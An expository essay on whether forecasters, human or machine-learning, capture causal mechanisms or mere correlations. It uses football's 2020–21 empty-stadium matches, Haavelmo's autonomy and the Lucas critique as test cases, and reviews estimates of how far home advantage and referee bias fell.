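# Structural breaks as tests of whether predictors model mechanisms or correlations

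## Removed causes and what they might reveal about a forecaster

In association football, the home team wins more often than the visitors. *Home advantage* is the extra goals or wins a team gets from playing at home, after allowing for how strong the two teams are. Proposed causes include travel, familiarity with the pitch, and the crowd, which may lift the home players or sway the referee. These causes are hard to separate in ordinary seasons because they occur together. In the spring of 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic stopped most professional football, and when the leagues resumed, they played in empty stadiums, in many countries well into 2021. This removed the crowds while leaving the teams and grounds the same.

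If crowds cause part of home advantage, bookmakers, statisticians and computer programs forecasting results in those months should have lowered their forecasts for home teams by about as much as the crowds had contributed. But a forecaster that had learned only that home teams tend to win had no reason to change anything. The *ghost games*, as matches without spectators came to be known, may therefore test whether a forecaster had captured a cause or merely a pattern that accompanied it. Economists have argued over tests of this kind since the 1940s, and their arguments give some reason for optimism but more for caution.

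### The terms, with football examples

A *correlation* is a tendency of two things to occur or move together, whatever the reason. In football, for example, playing at home correlates with winning. A *mechanism* is the way a cause produces its effect, and if we know it, we can predict what happens to the effect when somebody changes the cause from outside. One possible mechanism in football is that crowd noise leads the referee to award fewer free kicks against the home side, which helps it score more goals. If so, the home side should score less when the crowd is silenced. A correlation alone does not guarantee that such a prediction will hold. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates across Europe reasonably well, although changing the stork population would not affect births.

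An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever would otherwise have determined it. A league would be intervening on crowd size if it closed randomly chosen grounds to spectators. Comparing well-attended matches with poorly attended ones doesn't isolate the crowd's effect in the same way, because poor attendance usually has causes, such as a bad team or wet weather, that may also affect the result. A *natural experiment* is an event outside the researcher's control that changes a presumed cause roughly as an experimenter would. The pandemic is attractive as a natural experiment because it emptied stadiums for reasons unrelated to any team's form, but it changed other things at the same time.

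*Distribution shift* is the broadest of these terms. It covers any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. Applying a model fitted to the top division to the fourth involves a distribution shift, even though football itself hasn't changed. A *structural break* is one source of such shifts. It is a lasting change in the process that generates the data, so relationships fitted before it may no longer hold. The empty stadiums lasted long enough to count as one. Researchers also know when the grounds closed, whereas economists often have to estimate both how many breaks a series contains and when they happened, as *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) explains.

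A mechanism can survive a structural break. Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, describes a program trained in the winter of 2021 to diagnose COVID-19 from coughs, temperature and other symptoms. Used in the winter of 2024, it would diagnose the disease too often because far fewer people would have it, even if the illness still produced the same symptoms. Similarly, any effect a crowd has on a referee may be as reliable as before when a crowd is present. Ghost games broke the relationship between venue and result, which had held partly because the supporters were always there.

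### Why a good record does not settle the matter

Two imaginary forecasters, with invented numbers, illustrate the difficulty. Both predict the home team's expected margin in goals. The difference in strength between the teams is *s*, and *c* is 1 when supporters are present and 0 when they are not.

- Forecaster A: margin = *s* + 0.3
- Forecaster B: margin = *s* + 0.1 + 0.2*c*

As long as every match has a crowd, *c* is always 1 and both forecasters predict *s* + 0.3. No scoring rule can separate them, however many seasons of data are added. The data also don't favor B's particular split over any other pair of numbers that adds up to 0.3, such as 0.05 for the ground and 0.25 for the crowd. When a match has no crowd, A still predicts *s* + 0.3, while B predicts *s* + 0.1.

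Real football was never this simple, since attendances vary and a few matches took place behind closed doors before 2020, but the point applies beyond football. Cho notes that many different processes can produce exactly the same distribution of outcomes for a given input, and that learning from those data cannot remove the ambiguity as long as some variables in the process go unused. Schölkopf and colleagues draw a practical distinction between a purely statistical model, which predicts well while conditions stay the same, and a causal model, which should also predict well after an intervention. Both can have excellent records until conditions change.

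### Haavelmo's car

In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo (1944) distinguished a factor's *potential influence*, meaning how much the outcome would change if the factor moved, from its *factual influence*, meaning how much of the variation in a particular set of data comes from it. A factor that hardly ever moves can have a large potential influence and almost no factual influence. Football crowds before 2020 were close to being such a factor. A researcher who keeps only what the data seem to require tends to drop these factors from the model. Haavelmo thought economists often did this when they found that simple relations fitted well and discarded the rest of the theory, then met a "break in structure" that the discarded part would have explained.

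Haavelmo used the example of a car. Someone who ran speed tests on a flat, dry road could find a very accurate relation between the pressure on the throttle and the car's top speed, and could use it to drive at any speed required. They would have learned nothing about how the car works, and the relation might fail as soon as any working part changed. Haavelmo said that such a relation has very little *autonomy*, a term he took from his teacher Ragnar Frisch. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have much more, because they describe some parts of the car regardless of what happens in the others. This is the same idea as *invariance*, the property of a relationship that stays the same when other parts of the system change.

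He also expressed this in algebra. Suppose a set of equations describes an economy, with one equation for each mechanism. It may be possible to solve them so that each variable of interest depends only on outside factors. The solved equations describe the past exactly as well as the originals do. If one mechanism changes, all the other original equations still hold, but any or all of the solved ones may fail, because each may combine several mechanisms. Haavelmo called such relations *confluent*. "Home teams do 0.3 goals better" is confluent if some of the 0.3 comes from the crowd.

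A confluent relation can even have the opposite sign from the mechanism behind it. In another of his examples, a low interest rate encourages firms to borrow more than people save, and prices rise. Suppose that, for a time, banks raise the rate whenever lending exceeds saving. Prices and interest rates will then rise together in the data. An analyst who mistook this correlation for a mechanism would recommend lower rates to bring prices down, which would make the inflation worse.

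Autonomy is a matter of degree and is always relative to some class of changes. Haavelmo defined a relation as more autonomous the larger the set of possible structures under which it would hold. We cannot determine a relation's autonomy from its equation alone. Two relations may have the same form and fit the data equally well, and we can tell which will last only from knowledge of the world or by seeing the world change.

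### The Phillips curve and the Lucas critique

The most famous change of this kind in economics came in the 1970s. In 1958, A. W. Phillips fitted a curve to British data for 1861–1913, relating low unemployment to faster wage growth, and found that data from later decades lay close to it. In 1960, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for American prices and called it a "menu of choice" between unemployment and inflation. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, points out that Samuelson and Solow were more careful than their reputation suggests. They ran no regression, and they warned that policy itself might shift the curve. However, the large forecasting models of the period did contain a lasting trade-off, and some economists used them to argue for sustained inflation.

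Edmund Phelps in 1967 and Milton Friedman in 1968 objected on theoretical grounds. They argued that workers and firms care about what money will buy, so only unexpected inflation can change employment. Once workers and firms expect the inflation, the gain in employment disappears.

Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, published in 1976, showed how such an economy could nevertheless yield a fine-looking curve. In his model, sellers see the price in their own market but not the general price level. When their price rises, they cannot be sure whether their goods have become more valuable or all prices have gone up. They guess that it is some of each and produce a little more. The result, in simplified form, is

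output above trend = *k* × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose *k* is 0.5 and people expect inflation of 2 percent because that has long been the average. Output is then 1 percent above trend in a year of 4 percent inflation and 1 percent below it in a year of zero inflation. An economist who plots these years will see a stable trade-off, in which each extra point of inflation brings half a point of output. A government that believes the plot may then adopt 4 percent inflation permanently, expecting output to stay 1 percent above trend. But people come to expect 4 percent, the gap between actual and expected inflation falls to zero, and the extra output disappears. The slope can change too. In Lucas's model, *k* shrinks when the general price level becomes more erratic, because sellers learn that a rise in their own price is more likely to be part of a general rise in prices.

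The *Lucas critique* holds that a change in policy will change the relationships in an economic model. Those relationships come from people's decisions, which depend on what people expect, including what they expect of policy. Lucas accepted that the models of his day forecast well over short periods, but he thought their success had little to do with capturing the economy's structure. Forecasters routinely adjusted their equations after recent errors, so their forecasts could follow a gradually changing economy without anyone understanding why it was changing. *After Keynesian Macroeconomics*, a 1978 conference paper by Lucas and Sargent, likewise distinguished plain forecasting, a sophisticated kind of extrapolation, from predicting the effect of a new policy, which requires knowing which parts of the model the policy will leave unchanged.

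By then the old curve seemed to have failed. It had ruled out high inflation and high unemployment together (*stagflation*), but the United States had both in the 1970s. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) cites peaks in American inflation of 12 percent in December 1974 and over 14 percent in March 1980. Unemployment reached 9 percent in 1975. Phelps and Friedman deserve credit for publishing their objection before the worst of the stagflation.

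The 1970s are a less clear test of mechanism than the textbook version implies. According to Sergi, Keynesian economists replied that the parameters of their models had stayed stable through the period, and that adding supply shocks explained stagflation more simply. Later studies also disagree. Alogoskoufis and Smith, in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, used British and American data from the nineteenth century to 1987 and found large shifts in wage equations when the inflation process changed, in 1914 with the end of the classical gold standard and in the late 1960s as the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates broke down. Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found that the sharp turn in American monetary policy in October 1979 had little direct effect on the Phillips curve, at least until 1982. The critique seems logically right, but logic alone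 can't show how much it matters in a given case.

### The proposed test

Two models can both have perfect records and differ only when something changes, so the natural way to tell them apart is to wait for a change. Thomas Sargent made this argument in economics in 1976, using two equations that had identical errors under the existing policy, though only one would still hold under a new policy. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) applies the argument to machine learning, where a model that has learned the policy rule separately from the rest of the economy can swap in a new rule, but one that has learned only the combined pattern goes wrong when the rule changes.

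The proposed test is to find an event that removed a presumed cause, then check whether forecasts made without the cause differ by the right amount from those made with it. The amount matters as much as the direction. If home advantage really fell from 0.3 goals to 0.1, forecaster B did well, while forecaster A did badly, as did anyone who cut their estimate to zero because they thought crowds were the only cause.

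Whether a removed cause reveals much about a forecaster depends on what the event removed, what the test measures, how the forecaster adjusted, and how many breaks there were.

We can't say what the "right amount" of change in a forecast is unless we know what the event removed. The pandemic may have altered fitness, travel and fixture lists as well as crowds, and the size of the crowd effect must be estimated independently of the forecasts under test. A failure after a break is also uninformative until we know what broke. No forecaster is robust to every change, because Cho shows that for any pattern one can construct a world with the pattern reversed. In that world, the better a program has learned the old data, the worse it does on the new. The change must also be big enough, and going from a full stadium to an empty one is at least not modest. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*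 (2026) recounts some economists' argument that the public may take a long time to notice modest changes in policy. In that case, the old relationships continue and the rival models' predictions never diverge.

Forecasters can be scored on how small their errors are after the break or on whether the relationships inside their models held steady, and the two scores may favor different forecasters. The econometrician David Hendry disagreed with Lucas about what failures after a break show. The result of a single football match is mostly noise, so a forecaster can be right about the effect of crowds and still get a particular match wrong.

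Forecaster A could watch several rounds of ghost games, notice that home teams were doing worse than predicted, and refit the 0.3 to 0.1 without considering the crowd. A and B would then be indistinguishable again. Lucas's forecasters did much the same with their running corrections. The timing of a change in the forecasts or betting odds is therefore part of the evidence. A computer model trained after 2020 raises a further worry, because its training data may already contain the results.

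Finally, the thousands of matches played in empty stadiums all came from one structural break, the pandemic. A forecaster who responded to any upheaval by moving every prediction toward even odds would also have lowered the home teams' chances in 2020, and might have come close to the right number by luck.

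## Stating in advance what each kind of forecaster should predict

Forecaster B's equation used invented numbers for the ground and the crowd. For two equally strong teams, and with those numbers left unknown, it becomes

expected home margin = *a* + *k* × crowd

Here *crowd* replaces *c*, and *a* covers everything that would remain if the ground were empty, such as travel and familiarity with the pitch. The number *k* is what the supporters add, and is unrelated to the *k* in Lucas's equation.

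We know roughly how large the two are combined. Hegarty and Whelan (2022), in *The Wisdom of No Crowds*, used 4,338 matches from the top leagues of England, Germany, Italy and Spain. They estimated that before the pandemic, the home side in England, their baseline, did about 0.26 goals better than the teams' strengths implied. The estimates for the other three leagues were between 0.02 and 0.10 goals higher, but these differences were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

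Now take three forecasters who agree on the total and disagree about where it comes from.

| Forecaster | *a* | *k* | Margin with a crowd | Margin without a crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground only | 0.26 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Half and half | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Crowd only | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0 |

Like A and B, they disagree only about empty grounds. Researchers had defended something close to each position beforehand. Van de Ven (2011), in *Supporters are not necessary for the home advantage*, concluded that crowds play no part. Ponzo and Scoppa (2014), in *Does the Home Advantage Depend on Crowd Support?*, attributed about 60 percent of the advantage to crowds. On 15 May 2020, the day before the German Bundesliga resumed, Singleton, Schreyer and Reade (2020), in *Soccer returns in empty stadiums*, wrote that home advantage disappears without a crowd.

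### Why ordinary seasons leave the crowd effect unknown

Comparing well-attended matches with poorly attended ones does not isolate *k*, and the error can go in either direction. Ponzo and Scoppa point out that a home team in good form draws more spectators, which makes crowds look more helpful than they are. A strong visiting team also draws more spectators, which makes crowds look harmful. In *Echoes*, Reade, Schreyer and Singleton (2020) found that within a home team's season, each extra 1,000 spectators was associated with about a 0.3 percentage point lower chance of a home win. Anyone who mistook this correlation for a mechanism would conclude that 20,000 more supporters reduce their own team's chance of winning by six percentage points. The relationship faded toward zero once the analysis controlled for which team was visiting.

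Even a clean estimate of the effect of a few thousand spectators might not hold for an empty ground. The three economists, whose May article also appeared in The Conversation as *Football returns in empty stadiums*, estimated that cutting a crowd from 25,000 to 6,000 would reduce the away team's yellow cards by 0.05 per match, and that emptying the ground would reduce them by 0.5. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives a general reason to distrust such extensions, in the context of machine learning. A program that learns from limited data may favor a simple rule that fits well where examples are plentiful and badly where they are rare, even when the program is predicting an effect from its true cause.

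Of the 33,796 matches that Reade and colleagues collected from Italian, French and European competitions between 2002 and early 2020, only 160 took place behind closed doors. The top leagues of England, Germany and Spain had two between them. The margin of a single match has a standard deviation of about 1.6 goals, so an average over 160 matches has a standard error of about 0.13 goals, which is as large as the gap between neighboring forecasters in the table. This calculation also assumes that matches were closed at random, but leagues usually closed them as a punishment. The other outside evidence on the size of *k* came from derbies between clubs that share a stadium, where both teams know the pitch and neither has to travel. Hegarty and Whelan judged that all this evidence would have been of limited use to anyone setting odds.

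Machine-learning researchers call this kind of problem *underspecified*, meaning that many different solutions do equally well on the available data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) gives an example from epidemics that closely resembles *a* + *k*. In a standard model, an infected person passes on the disease at a rate β and stays infectious for *D* days on average. Early in an outbreak, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so only that difference can be estimated from the case counts. A β of 0.5 with a *D* of 5 gives growth of 0.3 a day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a *D* of 10. Later, the course of the outbreak depends on β and *D* separately. In the paper's simulation, two pairs of values that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders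 of magnitude.

The pair the program returned depended on the value of *D* at which it started searching. A football example shows how this would work. Suppose a program starts with *a* and *k* at zero and, after each match, adjusts each number in proportion to the error and to that number's input. The input for *a* is always 1. As long as every match has a crowd, the input for *k* is also always 1, so both numbers receive identical adjustments and end at 0.13. If the programmer had coded a full ground as 2 instead of 1, the crowd's share would have been about 0.21. If the program had started with *a* at 0.26 and *k* at zero, *k* would have stayed at zero. A program that has learned nothing about crowds can therefore produce the half-and-half forecast.

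A better record on familiar data helps little in choosing among such programs. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predicted people's eye pressure from their genes, each using different representatives of groups of closely related genetic variants. All performed about equally well on British test subjects, but their accuracy varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135.

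This changes what a failure in 2020 would mean. Some programs fail after a break because they learned to rely on a misleading cue that improved their accuracy in training. Image classifiers for skin cancer, for example, have relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. In football, a forecaster would have been equally accurate on past matches with the right *k* or the wrong one, so those matches gave it no evidence for choosing between them. No learning method can make up for missing evidence by itself. Richens and Everitt (2024) state in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. A program that was trained only on ordinary matches and failed on ghost games may still have been capable of learning about crowds.

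### What to put on record before the first ghost game

The cleanest way to find a forecaster's *k* is to ask about the same fixture with a full ground and with an empty one, and subtract. D'Amour and colleagues call this type of comparison a *contrastive evaluation*. Only the crowd changes, so any difference between the answers is due to it. Luck in the match doesn't affect the result either, because the method compares only forecasts.

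The forecaster has to commit to a size as well as a direction, because a test of direction alone would pass predictions of very different sizes. Two predictions published in May 2020 both expected home teams to win less often without fans. The Conversation article reported that home teams had won 46 percent of past matches with fans and 36 percent of those without. Agapov (2020), in *The sound of silence*, was head of trading at Betgenius, a company that supplies bookmakers, and was advising them to lengthen the odds on home wins by 4 to 5 percent on average. For a team whose backers would normally double their money, that lowers the implied chance of winning from 50 percent to about 48 percent. The 46 and 36 are raw averages that don't adjust for the strength of the teams, so they may overstate the effect of the crowd. Still, a drop from 46 to 36 percent would mean odds about 28 percent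 longer, roughly six times the change Agapov advised.

The direction of the effect is also less obvious than it looks. Reade, Schreyer and Singleton, in *Eliminating supportive crowds reduces referee bias*, cite evidence that some athletes choke in front of a supportive crowd. If home teams had done better in empty grounds, choking could have explained it. A forecaster who waits for the results before choosing an explanation can therefore account for either outcome.

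Agapov's article also shows why the date matters. It appeared on 26 May, ten days after the Bundesliga restarted, when the first results were already public. He based his reasoning on older research, including a study of 24 Italian matches without fans in 2006/07, and may well have held the same view earlier, but readers can't verify that from the article.

The margin of error for a predicted size should also be recorded in advance. The three forecasters predict falls of 0, 0.13 and 0.26 goals. A natural rule would count a forecast as correct if it is within 0.065 goals of the true crowd effect, which is half the distance between neighboring forecasts. But the true effect has to be estimated from real matches, and 100 ghost games would give a standard error of about 0.16 goals, so differences seen after a few weekends would be mostly noise. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 goals would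 take around 1,000 games.

Finally, the forecaster must know that the ground is empty. Predicting that governments would ban spectators is a task for people who study epidemics and politics, and a forecaster could have understood the effect of crowds perfectly without predicting the ban. *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, by Castle, Hendry and Fawcett, similarly separates the information that explains an outcome in normal times from the information about what drives a break. It argues that nobody can forecast a break successfully unless relevant information about it is available at the time. A program that rates football teams from past scores has no such information about a virus.

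In Richens and Everitt's theory, too, the agent is told what has changed and must then choose well without retraining. They compare it to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a particular treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients, and so must work out how it has affected their diseases and symptoms. Telling the agent about the change cannot spoil the test for a good agent, because one that could cope without the information can ignore it. But the observer mustn't reveal the consequence of the change. For example, a forecaster can be told that there will be no spectators, but not that home advantage is weaker without them, because that gives away much of the answer.

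Some programs have no input for the crowd. Such a program will keep predicting 0.26, the same as the ground-only forecaster, although the program, unlike that forecaster, includes no hypothesis about supporters.

### Rival explanations of a failure and of a success

Once the ghost games are over, a forecast may be right or wrong for several reasons, and its score alone will not show which. For each reason, at least one further observation would distinguish it from the others.

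| Result | Explanation | Observation that would separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The forecaster has no mechanism | The forecast stays the same for full and empty grounds, even after somebody explains that there will be no spectators |
| Failure | It has the mechanism, but nobody told it of the break | The forecast falls by the right amount as soon as somebody says that the ground is empty |
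| Failure | It has the mechanism with the wrong size | The forecast moves the right way by the wrong amount, and is wrong by a similar amount for older closed-door matches |
| Failure | Something else changed too | The forecast is right for older closed-door matches and wrong only for those of 2020 and 2021 |
| Success | The forecaster has the mechanism | The forecast was right before the first result, and remains right when some or all of the supporters return |
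| Success | Re-learning | The forecast moves only after ghost-game results arrive, and a copy frozen at the restart fails |
| Success | Recall | The success disappears when the training data stop before the restart |
| Success | Luck | Retrained copies disagree about *k*, or the forecast also moves after upheavals that leave the crowd in place |
| Success | The cause never mattered | Home advantage turns out the same in empty grounds, and forecasters that ignore the crowd do just as well |

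Asking the question again with the crowd removed is easy, and it shows whether the forecaster merely lacked the news. It is much harder to tell whether the forecaster misjudged the size of the crowd's effect or something else changed too, because that relies on the older closed-door matches, and 160 of them give only an imprecise answer. Other changes were likely in 2020, when leagues allowed more substitutions and players may have avoided close contact for fear of the virus. Suppose these changes lowered home advantage by 0.05 goals and the crowd's absence lowered it by 0.13. The half-and-half forecaster would then seem to have underestimated the crowd's effect, even though its estimate was exactly right.

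Errors can also cancel out. If the crowd were worth 0.20 goals and the other changes had raised home advantage by 0.07, the same forecaster's prediction would match the result even though its estimate of the crowd's effect was wrong. A successful forecast is therefore worth checking again when the supporters return, because the other changes may not end on the same day.

Luck is a more likely explanation for a program's success than for a person's, because a program's starting values alone can lead it to 0.13. Retraining is a good check. If twenty copies that differ only in their random starting points all give a *k* near 0.13, something in the data or the design is producing that value. If they scatter between 0 and 0.26, the one that passed was lucky. Agreement isn't proof, because copies that all start close to zero will agree on 0.13 for the reason given earlier, so the programmer should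 also vary how the program represents the crowd.

A correct forecast is least informative when the cause never mattered. If the true *k* were zero, the ground-only forecaster would be right, but so would every program that didn't represent the crowd at all. Only forecasters that assumed a crowd effect could have been wrong.

### How far one result should move an observer

Bayes' rule shows how much to conclude from a pass or a failure. It is convenient to state it in odds:

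odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result with the mechanism ÷ chance of the result without it)

The numbers here are invented. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a forecaster has the crowd mechanism, or odds of 3 to 7. The test is strict, with the effect size fixed in advance and the forecaster told about the empty grounds. A forecaster with the mechanism would pass 80 percent of the time, failing otherwise because it has the size wrong or because other things changed. One without the mechanism would pass 10 percent of the time. A pass is eight times as likely with the mechanism as without it, so it raises the odds to 24 to 7, a probability of about 77 percent. After a failure, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 to 0.9, and the probability falls to about 9 percent.

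Weaker tests give the following results from the same starting point.

| Test | Chance of a pass with the mechanism | Chance of a pass without it | Probability of the mechanism after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size fixed, forecaster told | 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |
| Direction only, forecaster told | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| Size fixed, forecaster not told | 20% | 10% | 46% | 28% |

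In the direction-only test, a pass raises the observer's confidence that the forecaster models the mechanism from 30 percent to only 39, because a forecaster without the mechanism would pass more often than not. For example, it could pass by shifting every prediction toward even odds when normal life stopped. Easy tests like this are still useful for ruling forecasters out, because one that modeled the effect of crowds would rarely get the direction wrong.

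Not telling the forecaster about the break weakens the test in the opposite way. Most forecasters will then fail whether or not they have the mechanism, so a failure lowers the probability that a forecaster has it only from 30 percent to 28. Much of the criticism that a model "didn't see the pandemic coming" relies on this kind of failure, which is about equally weak evidence that the model hadn't captured a mechanism.

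The two chances in each row matter more than the starting figure and are the hardest numbers to justify. The chance of a pass without the mechanism needs the most scrutiny, because it has to include passes due to re-learning, recall, luck and causes that never mattered. If the observer can't rule out that a program already had access to the results, that chance may be 70 or 80 percent even in a test with a strict size, and a pass is then almost no evidence of the mechanism. An observer can estimate part of this chance by running forecasters deliberately built without the mechanism through the same test, such as one that shrinks every home advantage by a random fraction, and counting how many pass.

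The calculation also depends on the hypothesis. Someone choosing between learning methods may care more about whether a method could learn the crowd mechanism from suitable data than about whether a program already had it in May 2020. If the program's training matches all had crowds, a capable method and an incapable one would pass about equally often, so the ratio is close to 1 and the result should barely change the observer's mind. To learn about the method, the observer would have to supply matches played in empty grounds, from leagues or years outside the test, retrain the program, and see whether its *k* moves toward the right value.

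## Checking what the empty stadiums removed

The three forecasters predicted that empty grounds would lower home advantage by 0, 0.13 or 0.26 goals. To score these predictions, we need to know how much the absence of supporters lowered it. Researchers began publishing estimates within months, but the estimates differed even though they covered largely the same matches.

### How far home advantage fell

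Leitner and Richlan, of the University of Salzburg, compared 645 matches from 2018/19 with 641 ghost games from 2019/20, in eight countries. According to Science News' *‘Ghost games’ spotlight the psychological effect fans have on referees*, home teams won 48.1 percent of the earlier matches and 39.8 percent of the ghost games. The share they lost rose from 27.6 to 36 percent.

Wunderlich, Weigelt and colleagues (2021), in *How does spectator presence affect football?*, compared 1,006 ghost games with 36,882 earlier matches from ten leagues and found no significant fall in home advantage, which doesn't rule one out. The home team's margin dropped from 0.33 to 0.22 goals in their model of ten seasons, just short of significance (p = 0.056), and from 0.27 to 0.23 when they used only matches from 2019/20. Their standard errors imply 95 percent intervals for the fall of about 0 to 0.22 goals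 over ten seasons and −0.08 to 0.17 within 2019/20. Both intervals include 0.13 and exclude 0.26, so these matches count against the crowd-only forecaster but don't clearly distinguish between the other two.

Benz and Lopez (2020), in *Estimating the change in soccer's home advantage during the Covid-19 pandemic*, modeled 17 European leagues separately. They assumed that each team's goals follow a Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of scoring 0, 1, 2 or more goals from a single expected number. For the home team, that number comes from

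log(expected goals) = league average + home term + own attack + weakness of the visitors' defense

The visitors' equation has the same form but no home term. The home term can take one value before the restart and another after it. Because the model is Bayesian, it gives a probability that the term fell. (The bivariate model also allows the two teams' goals to be correlated, but the correlation was so weak that Benz and Lopez set it to zero.) The probability of a fall exceeded 0.9 in seven of the 17 leagues. In six others, including the top divisions of England and Italy, the estimated home term rose. For two average teams, the home advantage typically fell from 0.317 to 0.243 goals.

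Other researchers found larger falls. *Do Fans Impact Sports Outcomes?* (Cross and Uhrig, 2023) found a fall of more than half in the top leagues of England, Germany, Italy and Spain. McCarrick and colleagues, whose work Benz and Lopez cite, found a fall of about half across 15 leagues.

| Study | Leagues | Home margin with crowds (goals) | Home margin without crowds (goals) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
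| Wunderlich and colleagues, 2019/20 only | 10 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 18% |
| Benz and Lopez | 17 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 23% |
| Wunderlich and colleagues, ten seasons | 10 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 32% |
| McCarrick and colleagues | 15 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 48% |
| Cross and Uhrig, early version | 4 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 57% |

Leitner, Daumann and colleagues (*The cauldron has cooled down*, 2022) reviewed 26 studies, including Leitner and Richlan's own. They classed ten as finding a strongly reduced home advantage, eight a reduced one, two a slightly reduced one and six no change. None found an overall increase. Wang and Qin (*The impact of crowd effects on home advantage of football matches*, 2023) reviewed 28 articles and also concluded that home advantage fell, by amounts that varied between countries.

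The tally looks more decisive than it is, because the reviewers counted each study's conclusion instead of combining effect sizes. They put both Wunderlich and colleagues and Benz and Lopez under "no change", although both estimated a fall. They put a study by Bryson and colleagues under "strongly reduced" because visiting teams received fewer yellow cards, but Reade and colleagues, who also worked on that study, report that it found no significant effect on home wins. The 26 studies also share many of the same matches, so they are far from independent.

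### Why the estimates differ

The result depends heavily on which leagues are studied. Tilp and Thaller (2020) reported in *Covid-19 Has Turned Home Advantage Into Home Disadvantage* that home teams' share of all points in the German Bundesliga fell from 54.35 percent to 44.1 percent. Playing at home had become a disadvantage, but the lower figure is based on only 83 games without spectators.

With so few matches per league, the estimates were bound to differ somewhat. If the true fall had been the same in all 17 of Benz and Lopez's leagues and equal to their typical estimate, chance alone would still have made home advantage appear to rise in about four, given the uncertainty in their results. It appeared to rise in six. The full spread, from a steep fall in Austria to a rise in Switzerland, is somewhat wider than chance would usually produce, so the leagues probably did differ, though by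 less than the raw estimates suggest.

The estimated effect of removing crowds also depends on which earlier seasons are used for comparison. Wunderlich and colleagues estimate that home advantage had already declined by about 10 percent over the decade before the pandemic, so ignoring this decline would mean attributing some of it to the missing crowds. *A complete season with attendance restrictions confirms the relevant contribution of spectators* (Sors, Grassi and colleagues, 2022) covers the top two divisions of five countries. In its match counts, the share of home wins exceeded the share of away wins by 17.0 percentage points between 2014 and 2019, and by 14.1 points in the part of 2019/20 with crowds. In 2020/21, when 91 percent of matches had no spectators, the gap was 9.0 points. The fall is therefore about 8 points when measured from 2014 to 2019, or about 5 when measured from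 the part of 2019/20 with crowds.

Differences in team strength could also be mistaken for a change in home advantage, because leagues stopped with roughly a third of the season left and the remaining fixtures didn't give strong and weak teams equal numbers of home matches. Konaka (2021), in *Home advantage of European major football leagues under COVID-19 pandemic*, estimated every team's strength and the league's home advantage together. He found that home advantage clearly fell in Germany and Spain but not in England, where he attributed the apparent fall to the fixture list. The English result is fragile because it rests on only five estimates from overlapping groups of matches. Sors and colleagues avoided the problem more simply by using a complete season, in which every team played every opponent in its division both at home and away.

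Benz and Lopez also blame the statistical model. They simulated seasons with a known home advantage and tried to recover it. Linear regression missed by 0.38 to 0.55 goals on average, while their Poisson model missed by 0.05 to 0.08. A third model, which predicted the goal difference from the gap in strength between the teams, missed by 0.06 to 0.09 without using the Poisson distribution, so most of the improvement seems to come from how a model represents team strength. The linear regression gave every team one term for home matches and another for away matches, which made the league's overall home advantage hard to estimate. Wunderlich and colleagues' regression avoids this problem because it has no team terms, but it relies on the remaining fixtures being roughly fair.

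Some of the difference comes from how researchers calculated uncertainty. Scoppa found that home advantage almost halved, but Wunderlich and colleagues criticize that study for entering each match twice, once for each team. Because a win for one team is a defeat for the other, treating the two entries as separate evidence can make a result look more certain than it is.

### The effect on referees

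The effect on yellow cards is much clearer. In Wunderlich and colleagues' data for 2019/20, visiting teams received 0.33 more yellow cards per match than home teams when there was a crowd, while home teams received 0.15 more in the ghost games. This change of 0.48 cards is about seven times its standard error, whereas the fall in goals was always less than twice its standard error. Sors and colleagues found almost no gap in 2020/21, with 1.95 cards per match for home teams and 1.99 for visitors.

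Cards are about as random as goals. In the pre-pandemic matches that Reade and colleagues collected, the difference between the two teams' cards had a standard deviation of 1.64, and the difference in goals had one of 1.62. But the effect on cards is about four times as large as the effect on goals in Wunderlich and colleagues' ten-season model, so a study of goals would need around 17 times as many matches to detect its effect with equal confidence.

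Leitner and Richlan found that yellow cards in their ghost games rose by about 26 percent for home teams and about 3 percent for visitors. But in closed-door matches before the pandemic, Reade and colleagues found that home teams' cards hardly changed and visitors' cards fell by about 20 percent. The two results would be consistent if something else about 2020 had raised everyone's cards by about a quarter, because 1.26 × 0.8 is close to 1. Comparing the two teams within the same match largely removes such a change, so the gap in cards is better evidence of the crowd's effect than either team's total.

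The gap could have narrowed because players behaved differently, with referees as biased as ever. Reade and colleagues checked this for the 35 closed-door matches with suitable records of fouls. Visiting teams committed about as many fouls as usual but received one fewer card for every 22 fouls. Reade and colleagues also cite an experiment in which qualified English referees judged possible fouls with and without crowd noise. The noise made the referees less certain and more favorable to the home team. Since only the noise changed, this experiment supports the same mechanism without relying on the pandemic.

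Fairer refereeing may not have changed many results. Benz and Lopez estimate that home teams' advantage in yellow cards fell in 15 of 17 leagues. In Portugal's top division and Germany's second, they put the probability of a fall at 98 percent or higher, yet home advantage in goals rose slightly in both. A player who receives a yellow card stays on the pitch unless he receives another. A forecaster could have correctly predicted that referees would treat visitors more fairly and still have overestimated how many more matches the visitors would win.

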